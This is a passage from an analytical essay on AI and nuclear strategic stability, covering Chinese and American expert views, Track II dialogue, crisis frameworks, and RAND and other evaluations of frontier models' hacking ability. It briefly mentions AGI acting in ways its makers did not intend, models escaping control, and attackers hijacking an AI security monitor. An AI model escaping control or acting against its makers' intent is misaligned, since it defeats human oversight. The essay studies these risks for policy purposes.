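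Cyberattack may be the most serious of the three for crisis stability. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that an AI-driven attack could paralyze nuclear systems before a government could detect it and identify the attacker. The pressure to use nuclear weapons would be greatest in a country that plans to launch on warning. A third party could also use such an attack to try to start a crisis between two nuclear powers. Chinese writers cite reported American efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear program by cyberattack as an example of what China might face. They recommend backup networks and command systems whose structure is harder for an enemy to predict and map.

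### AI in China's own nuclear command

Chinese experts also think AI could benefit NC3 by improving early warning, suggesting responses, protecting command networks from hackers and restoring communications after an attack. PLA writers have discussed giving missile launchers more autonomy, though they see reliability, law, public opinion and the military's distrust as obstacles.

Most of the drawbacks Chinese scholars describe, such as poor training data and fake videos, also appear in RAND and SIPRI studies. One passage that Su and Yuan translated adds that automated warning systems could make false alarms harder for people to stop.

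The US Defense Department believes that China is building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. If Chinese leaders used faster warning to launch sooner rather than to check alarms, they would face the danger that the defense university's analysts described.

Chinese experts broadly agree that people should make the final decision. Most would accept AI in a supporting role, but some want nuclear powers to ban it from nuclear command altogether and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. China's political system gives them another reason to want human control, because the Communist Party insists on complete command of the military. Su and Yuan think this tradition could limit some of the risks of AI. It would protect less against a system that misinformed the Party's leaders.

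These assessments do not show how much AI China's nuclear forces use. Chinese writers mostly discuss other countries' systems, and two PLA analysts took their list of nuclear applications from an English-language article by the British-based scholar James Johnson. Chinese and Western experts may therefore name the same applications because they have read the same work.

In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a May brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) still found very little public information about AI in Chinese NC3. Yuan again reports that experts are generally confident strategic stability can survive. But the brief's summary of expert opinion closely follows the wording of the 2023 bibliography, so it is weak evidence that Chinese views stayed the same after language models spread. Yuan also describes a problem that matters more as these models improve. If neither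 side can tell how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, neither can predict what that AI will recommend in a crisis.

### Blame and official policy

Some Chinese authors hold the United States mainly responsible for the danger. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that Washington is bringing AI into conventional and now nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They group the consequences under two of the three kinds of stability that Geist and Lohn used. For crisis stability, they warn of preemptive nuclear strikes and escalation. For arms race stability, they expect a competition in which technology becomes harder to control and each side knows less about what the other can do.

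In Yuan's summary of the technical part of their case, American surveillance with AI could find Chinese nuclear forces on land and at sea and expose them to long-range strikes, and AI could also make American missile defense more accurate. AI would therefore improve both of the American capabilities behind the missile defense problem described earlier.

Ding and Jiang want a global code of conduct and more cooperation with the United States, but they also want China to strengthen its "intelligence warfare capabilities." The phrase almost certainly means warfare with AI, not espionage. The Chinese term behind it, *zhinenghua*, has been hard to translate. The official English version of China's 2015 defense white paper used "smart," and others now use "intelligentized." If China followed this advice, Americans could make the same complaint about Chinese AI that Ding and Jiang make about American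 AI. They may already have grounds to, since Yuan cites research indicating that Beijing has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to eventually track American submarines around the world.

Chinese government policy is vaguer than the scholars' proposals. In a 2021 position paper, China called for human control of weapon systems but did not explicitly mention nuclear command. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, it repeated that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapon systems under their control. Neither paper adopts the ban on AI in nuclear command that some scholars want, nor does the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi.

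In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit. Analysts cited by Yuan think Beijing wants to keep its options open. One Chinese author has criticized a similar ambiguity in the government's position on autonomous weapons, arguing that it reduces China's influence over the rules.

### Differences from American authors

Chinese and American authors disagree most about China's growing arsenal. Stokes and colleagues at CNAS see the buildup as one reason the nuclear order has become more volatile. The Brookings writer argues that the buildup generally helps stability because it makes China's ability to retaliate more certain, and that Americans object because they are used to nuclear superiority. Ellsberg's calculation supports the Chinese argument for missiles that can survive an attack, but gives much less support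 to a large force in fixed silos that China would have to launch on warning.

This reflects an older dispute about whether the United States should accept that China can retaliate. The Brookings writer thinks that if Washington did, the two countries could have a stable relationship despite their unequal forces. American opponents worry that a China confident in its deterrent would take more risks in a conventional conflict. Better evidence about AI would not settle this dispute, but the dispute affects how each side interprets the technology, because a tracking satellite looks more threatening if its owner openly wants to limit the damage from retaliation.

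Chinese and American experts differ mostly in emphasis on poor training data, hacking, shorter decision times and human control. The technical dispute over tracking does not divide them by country either. Chinese skeptics and American specialists such as Glaser doubt that one major power could disarm another, while other experts in both countries find this more plausible.

The wide Chinese meaning of stability was still visible in July 2026, when Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) released the podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*. It brought together Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who has written about the link between cyber and nuclear stability, and Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Only the first two of its nine listed topics are about how AI changes strategic stability or creates new instabilities.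 The others include Chinese technology companies, trust between cultures and the official US-China dialogue on AI, which the two governments had resumed. By then, CISS had held an unofficial dialogue with Brookings on the same subject for several years.

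## 2019 to 2026: Brookings and Tsinghua on which uses to govern first

Chinese and American experts have also worked on these problems together. In October 2019, Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua center, began a series of meetings on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings Track II talks because the participants speak for themselves, not for their governments. Participants can discuss subjects that officials avoid, but they cannot make binding commitments.

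RAND and SIPRI also brought together people with opposing views, but their own researchers wrote up the results. Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have published signed exchanges, so readers can see who holds which opinion. The meetings are private, however, and participants who want them to continue may leave their sharpest disagreements out of what they publish.

According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each would know exactly what the other meant.

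### Sisson's four phases of a crisis

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a method for deciding which dangers the two governments should tackle first. Three other participants replied in the same publication: Colin Kahl, a co-author of CNAS's 2025 report, and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian from the Chinese side.

Sisson examines how an AI application might lead to a crisis that harms civilians, whereas most frameworks focus on whether it changes the incentives to use nuclear weapons. She separates governance, which makes such crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm when they happen.

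In her model, a crisis between states begins with an initiator, either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a provocative or dangerous way. A military platform then acts, affecting people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. The harmed country responds, perhaps by repairing the damage at home, fighting the forces it holds responsible, or retaliating. If it uses AI systems to respond, these can also fail or provoke, and the cycle starts again.

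Sisson lists seven types of initiator. Apart from the 1983 false alarm, the examples here are hypothetical.

| Source | Type of initiator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Identifiable error in the AI model | Software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and engineers can find out why |
| Technical failure | Unidentifiable error in the AI model | A drone changes course for reasons nobody can reconstruct |
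| Technical failure | Unintentional distortion of a signal | Sunlight on clouds looks like a missile launch, as in 1983 |
| Government use | Intentional disruption | One side jams the other's satellite |
| Government use | Intentional destruction | A cyberattack wrecks a radar |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorized disruption | An officer jams a satellite without orders |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorized destruction | A cyber weapon spreads beyond its target and disables a power plant |

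The list has gaps. It doesn't cover the faulty chip that caused the American false alarms of June 1980, which was neither an error in a model nor a signal distorted by nature. More importantly, the scheme starts from an incident, but AI that tracked a rival's submarines could weaken the rival's deterrent for years without disrupting or destroying anything. The application that worries most other authors therefore has no clear place on the list.

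### Three ways to rank the dangers

Sisson wants the two governments to agree on how to rank initiators and responses before they argue about particular ones. She offers three methods. Governments could multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest to military use. Under any of these methods, they could also choose how much weight to give civilian harm.

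The choice of method can change the order completely, as these invented figures show.

| System | Chance of a crisis per year | Seriousness | Chance × seriousness | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous patrol vessel | 10 percent | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| AI tool for cyberattacks | 4 percent | 100 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| AI in missile warning | 0.1 percent | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

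Missile warning ranks first by risk, the cyber tool by number of scenarios, and the patrol vessel by readiness. The risk ranking is fragile. If the true chance of a crisis caused by missile warning were 0.01 percent, its score would drop from 10 to 1 and it would tie for last. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Scenario counts omit any that nobody has imagined, and readiness predictions need constant updating.

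Sisson doesn't say which uses are most urgent or which the two governments could most easily agree on, and she sees no basis for trusting one method more than the others. Her scheme is a way to organize a negotiation and, unlike SIPRI's lists, includes no verdicts on any application.

Kahl points out that much AI software with military uses also sits in civilian networks, and that an observer usually cannot tell which drones or satellites use AI. An agreement to limit military AI would therefore need intrusive inspections, which both sides would see as espionage. He prefers steps that avoid this problem, such as announcing AI-enabled exercises in advance, exchanging principles for testing, and agreeing on ways to verify that a voice or text message in a crisis is genuine.

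Verifying messages looks like one of the easier steps, because both governments need a channel they can trust. Kahl also suggests that each government promise not to disrupt the other's NC3 with AI. Such a promise would matter more for nuclear stability but would be much harder to enforce. Intruders try to avoid detection, and a government that found one might not be able to tell whether AI had been used.

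### A collision at sea

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel turns across the path of a Chinese coast guard ship in the South China Sea at night. They collide, and three Chinese sailors drown. In Sisson's terms, the action and the effect are clear within minutes, but the initiator is not. The vessel's software may have misjudged the Chinese ship's course, or rough seas may have interfered with the vessel's radar. A Chinese officer may have jammed its navigation without orders, or an American commander may have told it to block the Chinese ship.

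These causes call for very different responses, but they look the same from the deck of the Chinese ship. Beijing could rescue its crew and ask for an explanation, or it could seize the vessel, as it seized an American underwater drone in 2016. It could also send its own autonomous vessels to push the American ones away, which would put more machines that might fail in the same waters.

Kahl also proposes that both countries require a human to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters. That rule would not have prevented this collision, because the vessel was only steering and used no weapons. His proposal for standard communication procedures after an accident would help more, if Beijing believed the messages it received.

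Sun suggests keeping detailed logs of cases in which an AI system behaves in ways its operators don't expect. Sharing them could make an explanation more believable. Say Beijing starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the collision was deliberate. It would learn little from an American denial, since Washington would deny a deliberate collision too. But suppose the United States would hand over the vessel's log after 80 percent of accidents and could produce a convincing fake after only 20 percent of deliberate collisions. If the log arrives, Beijing's suspicion should fall to about 3 percent. If it doesn't, the suspicion should rise to about 31 percent, even if the collision was an accident and the navy kept the log secret only to protect its software.

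### What Sun and Xiao dispute

Sun accepts the four phases but doubts that anyone can use the risk formula, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Sun considers readiness the most practical basis for a ranking, though an immature technology can suddenly come into use. Language models came into use in roughly this way after SIPRI left advisory software off its 2020 lists. Sun would therefore start with systems close to deployment and keep monitoring the rest. Sun suggests that joint exercises cover unintended escalation on land borders or in contested waters, which would include a collision like the one above.

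Sun also doubts that states can separate nuclear from conventional systems, because many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both purposes. Sun would rather states became better at judging, during a crisis, whether an activated system has a nuclear purpose. This proposal is realistic about entanglement, but it would make states rely more on systems that combine and interpret data, which are likely to use AI.

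The two Chinese participants put more weight on politics than Sisson does. Tsinghua published Xiao's reply to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) on its site in November. Xiao describes AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Beijing sees American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race" as attempts to contain China. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path.

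Xiao treats Sisson's admission that nobody can estimate the probability of a crisis as a sign of this dilemma. But the lack of data on AI accidents is a different problem, because two friendly governments would face it too. The claim that trust is the only path also seems too strong, because trust matters most for promises that nobody can check. Kahl notes that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals during the Cold War, and Xiao's own example of successful cooperation, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, came from two governments that distrusted each other.

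Sun and Xiao both call for "red lines," but Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers would ban, while Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two countries accept that they cannot cooperate. Officials who agreed to "establish red lines" could therefore have opposite ideas of what they had promised.

In a closing comment, Sisson agrees that her model leaves out technical detail and politics. She had found most discussion of military AI either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on, and she wanted a simple structure that well-intentioned people could use "when the time is right."

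### Imagining AI in Cold War crises

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* is a commentary supporting the 2024 statement. It discusses what an AI trained on Cold War doctrine and procedures might have done in three crises in which a person showed restraint.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missiles. Soviet troops or submarine commanders might have responded with nuclear weapons. Kennedy instead chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy, including an offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. An AI that followed the prevailing view would have favored the strikes.

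The commentary argues that an AI might have accepted the September 1983 warning of an attack, which Petrov doubted because it showed only five missiles. During NATO's Able Archer exercise two months later, crews loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were fake, and Soviet forces readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, understood what was happening and advised against responding in kind. An AI trained on standard procedures would probably have recommended a nuclear alert.

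This method assumes much of its conclusion, since a machine that only repeats doctrine cannot improve on it. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning about five missiles as a simple rule. The doctrine may also have been less dangerous than the commentary supposes, if Moscow would have waited for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the 1983 case more modestly, as an example of the false alarms that AI in early warning might produce.

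The choice of cases also favors people. In each case a person made the right decision, and the list could not include a crisis that ended in nuclear war because none has. In the Cuban missile crisis, the typical human adviser did no better than the imagined machine. Three good decisions are also weak evidence of how reliable people are. People who got such decisions wrong 30 percent of the time would still get three in a row right about a third of the time.

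Asking a current model what it would have done in the 1962 crisis would not settle the question, because its training data includes the outcome. A fairer test would disguise the crisis or use a model trained only on earlier texts, and would give the same information to officers who didn't recognize the case.

The Brookings commentary concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people, and that AI can check human thinking. Its cases are better evidence about advice than about launch authority, because the immediate decisions were whether to bomb missile sites in Cuba and whether to raise an alert during Able Archer. The commentary argues from the Cuban case that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, which is more than governments have promised.

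### From the 2024 statement to the talks of 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Brookings commentary credits five years of Track II dialogue with laying the groundwork. That is plausible, but Brookings has an interest in saying so. The United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022, so the dialogue would have mattered mainly by helping persuade China, and the public record doesn't show how much it helped.

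The United States and China held a round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow's newspaper that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Beijing suspects this is their main purpose, it will probably share less.

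The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. This use of "stability" is closer to the broad meaning common among Chinese scholars than to the nuclear one. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that one of the summit's most profound results was the start of work on institutions to manage the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities.

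The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Including AI in the trade talks may have made the dialogue easier to start, but it could also leave the officials responsible for nuclear forces with little role in it.

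Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans in a speech on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

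*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar gaps as work for the November round. Negotiators would have to define what counts as a major risk and decide which events to report, how quickly, and what to do if a country failed to report one. Its examples of incidents were models that escape or slip out of control, so a collision between patrol vessels might not qualify. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round had taken place.

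Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This version might cover only the final order for a large attack, whereas the broader one would also cover a sonar operator's software.

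The Chinese account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

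### A human decision based on a false report

An incident earlier in 2026 suggests that such a pledge might change little. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated through the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war."

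The account relies on four anonymous sources, and boarding a cargo ship is far less serious than nuclear war. The incident is still one of the real cases closest to what SIPRI's researchers feared, because a mistake by non-nuclear AI nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. People were involved throughout, since an analyst used the chatbot, officers planned the operation, and officials stopped it. Both versions of Bessent's pledge would have permitted everything that happened.

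The 2024 statement has the same limit. It covers only decision-making, one of five functions of nuclear command listed in Shanahan's article for the Arms Control Association. The others are managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, and directing forces to carry out decisions. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers similarly argues that researchers and policymakers have fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and so neglected more realistic threats.

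Giving people the means to check an AI system's work matters more than having them present. Suppose software writes 10,000 intelligence summaries a year, 100 of them contain a serious mistake, and human officers make every decision. If the officers see only the summaries and catch one mistake in 10, they will pass on 90 flawed summaries. If they also see the original evidence and catch nine in 10, they will pass on 10.

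Sun comes closest to addressing this problem. Sun writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, so governments should have to show that the control is genuine. But Sun would also let some intelligence and surveillance systems run with no human in the loop, on the grounds that they don't directly cause deaths, though the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship didn't directly cause any either.

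A military could demonstrate control by planting false reports in exercises and measuring how many its staff caught. Counting how often operators reject a machine's advice would be a poor test, since someone who never rejects it may be careless or may have an excellent machine. Neither government is likely to share the exercise results, because a rival could learn from them which kinds of deception work.

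## 2025 and 2026: RAND on cyberattack and artificial general intelligence

A promise about human control covers one kind of decision, and most frameworks judge one application at a time, so neither suits a general-purpose frontier model well. In 2018, Geist and Lohn considered what would happen if AI tracked missile launchers or advised a president. By 2025, RAND researchers were asking how the balance of power might be affected if one kind of system could do almost any intellectual work.

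Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces RAND's work on the subject, Mitre and Predd write that few people a decade ago expected to see AGI in their lifetimes. They consider its exact threshold unknown and perhaps unknowable, but expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries regardless. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, similarly treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose military effects depend on organization, culture and doctrine as well as software.

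This wider view includes effects that a list of applications can miss, but it makes judgments harder to check. A claim that AGI would upset the balance of power cannot be tested in advance, unlike a claim that a sonar array detects submarines.

### Five national security problems

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company could, at the touch of a button, produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he and Joel Predd wrote a month earlier. The last column of this table applies the earlier frameworks' reasoning to Mitre's list of problems.

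| Problem | What AGI might do | How this could lead to a nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Suddenly give one country a decisive weapon | A rival fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate |
| Systemic shifts | Change the balance of power as militaries adopt it widely | A country that is falling behind relies more on nuclear weapons |
| Empowered nonexperts | Coach unskilled people in making malware or other dangerous weapons | A small group attacks, and the victim blames a rival state |
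| Artificial entities | Act on its own in ways its makers did not intend | A government mistakes the AI's actions for a rival's |
| Instability | Start a race driven by what countries believe about AGI | A country acts early because it overestimates its rival's progress |

The first four problems are all possible causes of the fifth. The first two also rest on different expectations. A wonder weapon matters most if its inventor gains a large advantage at once, whereas Mitre's account of systemic shifts relies on Horowitz's historical finding that adopting a technology well is more important than inventing it first.

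Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike," which would leave the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. The phrase adapts an old term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power hit by such a cyberattack would still have its missiles.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable or provide a perfect defense against retaliation. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks, or deliver weapons in other ways.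 Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups build biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

Another contributor, RAND's Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they expect, so they might start a war to prevent a disarming capability even if Fearon is right that such a capability is impossible.

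### Four competitions in future warfare

In a January 2026 report, Burdette and six colleagues, including Mueller, David Frelinger and Geist, divided the general question into smaller ones. They examined four competitions found in most kinds of warfare: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense.

The report's argument about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 advanced fighters face 950 cheaper drones. If each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500,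 so they win with about 300 left.

China's crewed J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, which under this law would make up for a 22-to-1 disadvantage in lethality. But the law assumes that every aircraft can engage every enemy, and numbers matter less when they cannot. Large numbers of cheap aircraft could strengthen or weaken strategic stability. They might reassure a weaker country that it can defend itself without nuclear weapons, or alarm one that has spent its money on a few expensive aircraft.

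Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help the side that hides. They discuss the "fog-of-war machines" from Geist's 2023 book. These machines could direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic, and reveal some real units when that would add to the enemy's confusion. ScienceBlog reports their view that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have.

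RAND had published this idea before. *Military Deception* (2019), a War on the Rocks essay that RAND also published, called deception a possible "killer app" for AI and argued that AI could be at least as useful to hiders as to finders. Participants in the 2018 workshops had disagreed on this question, so the later report moves toward the view of those who trusted in hiding.

If Burdette and colleagues are right, second-strike forces should remain hard to find, which is good for first-strike stability. But the report is mainly about conventional war, and it contains no new measurements of how well submarines or mobile missiles can hide.

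The authors expect military command to remain mixed, with senior leaders setting goals and local units deciding how to reach them. AI would make both levels more capable, but front-line units would still know things that headquarters did not, so local commanders would keep enough freedom to cross a rival's threshold by mistake.

The report recommends that the US military use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive opponents, support this mixed form of command, and withstand cyberattacks. None of these uses directly threatens a rival's nuclear forces the way tracking submarines does. If the United States followed this advice, China might have somewhat less reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent, although large numbers of American drones near its coast would create other worries.

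### Why cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects

States have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes, although writers have called them strategic for decades. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that their use has been limited because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

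Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three constraints, expertise most of all. AI agents, which pursue goals with some autonomy, can take over work that few people know how to do. Suppose that cutting off power across a country means breaking into 50 utilities, and that each break-in takes 10 experts six months. An attacker that wanted to be ready in six months would need 500 experts, or 50 if agents could do 90 percent of the work.

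AI is likely to help less with prediction. An agent could simulate a power grid and try out attacks on it, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's information about the real grid. Operators may also respond unexpectedly, for example by switching to manual control.

Secrecy depends partly on law and organization. An officer planning a campaign may not be allowed to know which cyber operations are available, and better software does not change who has clearance. AI might ease this constraint a little by reducing the number of people who need to know about an operation.

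Because of these differences, relieving the shortage of experts helps attacks on civilian infrastructure much more than it helps attacks meant to disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker that wants to hurt an economy can make up for poor prediction by attacking more targets. If only half of its 50 break-ins work on the day, it still cuts off 25 utilities. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival cannot accept that failure rate.

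Sulmeyer's argument also matters for crisis stability. A state loses access to a rival's network when the rival finds the intruder or repairs the flaw that let the intruder in. If AI helps defenders do this faster, a state that has prepared a large attack may feel pressure to use it early in a crisis, while it still works.

### Evidence on hacking ability in 2026

RAND has tested the claim about expertise directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (May 2026) describes a trial RAND ran for the British government's AI Security Institute, in which people below expert level attempted hacking tasks with and without AI. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges.

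A month later, RAND published a different result for newer AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans and found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The two results are compatible because a novice in the earlier trial had to understand and carry out the AI's suggestions, while an agent can do most of the work itself.

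AI models improved similarly fast in other tests. The security firm Irregular found that frontier models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late fall, according to Just Security. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, tested 18 models and found that only one could carry out an attack from start to finish. But four gained full control of a network domain, and four others moved from one machine to another. A human attacker could use such models for part of an operation.

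The most prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

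The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters for Sulmeyer's argument because making reliable tools to exploit flaws takes some of the scarcest skills in the field. Progress there supports the claim that AI relieves the shortage of experts, even if the model is not much better at finding flaws. It is much weaker evidence that AI can predict the effects of an attack, since a model that can take over a computer cannot necessarily predict how doing so will affect a country's power supply.

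### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

ScienceBlog calls the cyber chapter of Burdette and colleagues' report a rare note of optimism. Attackers have an advantage today because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could start to reverse this by writing software with fewer flaws.

A simplified example shows why having fewer flaws could help so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that attackers could use. Defenders find and fix 90 percent of them, attackers find half, and the two searches are independent. Each flaw then has a 5 percent chance of being both known to the attackers and still open, so the attackers have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding nothing they can use. If better programming cuts the number of flaws to 10, that chance rises to 60 percent.

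The searches may not be independent, because both sides could use similar models that find the same flaws. In that case, defenders gain a great deal by searching first. Project Glasswing was meant to give them that head start, but the head start was short. In June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

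Andrew Lohn, Geist's co-author in 2018, has since studied the same question at CSET. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he concluded that there is no single answer. A related paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might strengthen or weaken those arguments.

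Both Sulmeyer and Burdette's team could be right, but at different times. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. The short term could last a while in critical infrastructure. If operators replace 5 percent of their remaining old software each year, about 60 percent of it will still be running after 10 years. AI can look for flaws in old software too, but operators still have to install each repair without shutting down essential facilities such as power stations.

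### What follows for nuclear command systems

None of this evidence comes from attacks on NC3. NC3 is largely isolated from public networks, and much of it runs on specialized equipment that outsiders cannot easily obtain and study. A model's success against commercial software therefore does not show that it could block a launch order or send a false one.

Isolation changes which skills an attacker needs. The main difficulty is getting in, which may take a spy, a corrupt contractor or a tampered component, and AI does little to provide those. A frontier model also needs far more computing power than an isolated military computer is likely to have, so it could not run there. It would have to write a smaller program in advance, and nobody could correct that program's mistakes once it was inside. Fearon's point about rehearsal applies especially strongly here, because an attacker would have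 to disable several separate channels at the same moment without having tried it before.

Isolated systems can still be attacked. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet. If an attacker obtained a copy of a nuclear system's software, a frontier model could help search it for flaws. Operators may also be slow to repair such software because they must be certain the repair will not break anything.

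The AI that militaries are adding to their networks could give attackers a new way into them. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues warn that an enemy who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network it was supposed to protect. This is an argument for keeping such tools out of NC3, or at least for limiting what they can control.

A cyberattack could also affect nuclear decisions without touching NC3. Military bases use civilian electricity and communications, and a government that suddenly lost both might suspect that a nuclear strike was coming. If hacking becomes easier, governments will probably find more intruders in networks close to their nuclear forces, and more groups will be capable of such intrusions. States already struggle to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and with more possible culprits they could also blame the wrong country.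 The 2026 evidence gives more reason to worry about this kind of mistake than about a hacked missile.

### AGI Rideout

In April 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed a strategy for the period before AGI arrives. It rejects an all-out race but does not try to slow AI down. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the transition whatever course it takes, and to keep its options open afterward. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that can "ride out" an attack and still retaliate does not need to launch on warning.

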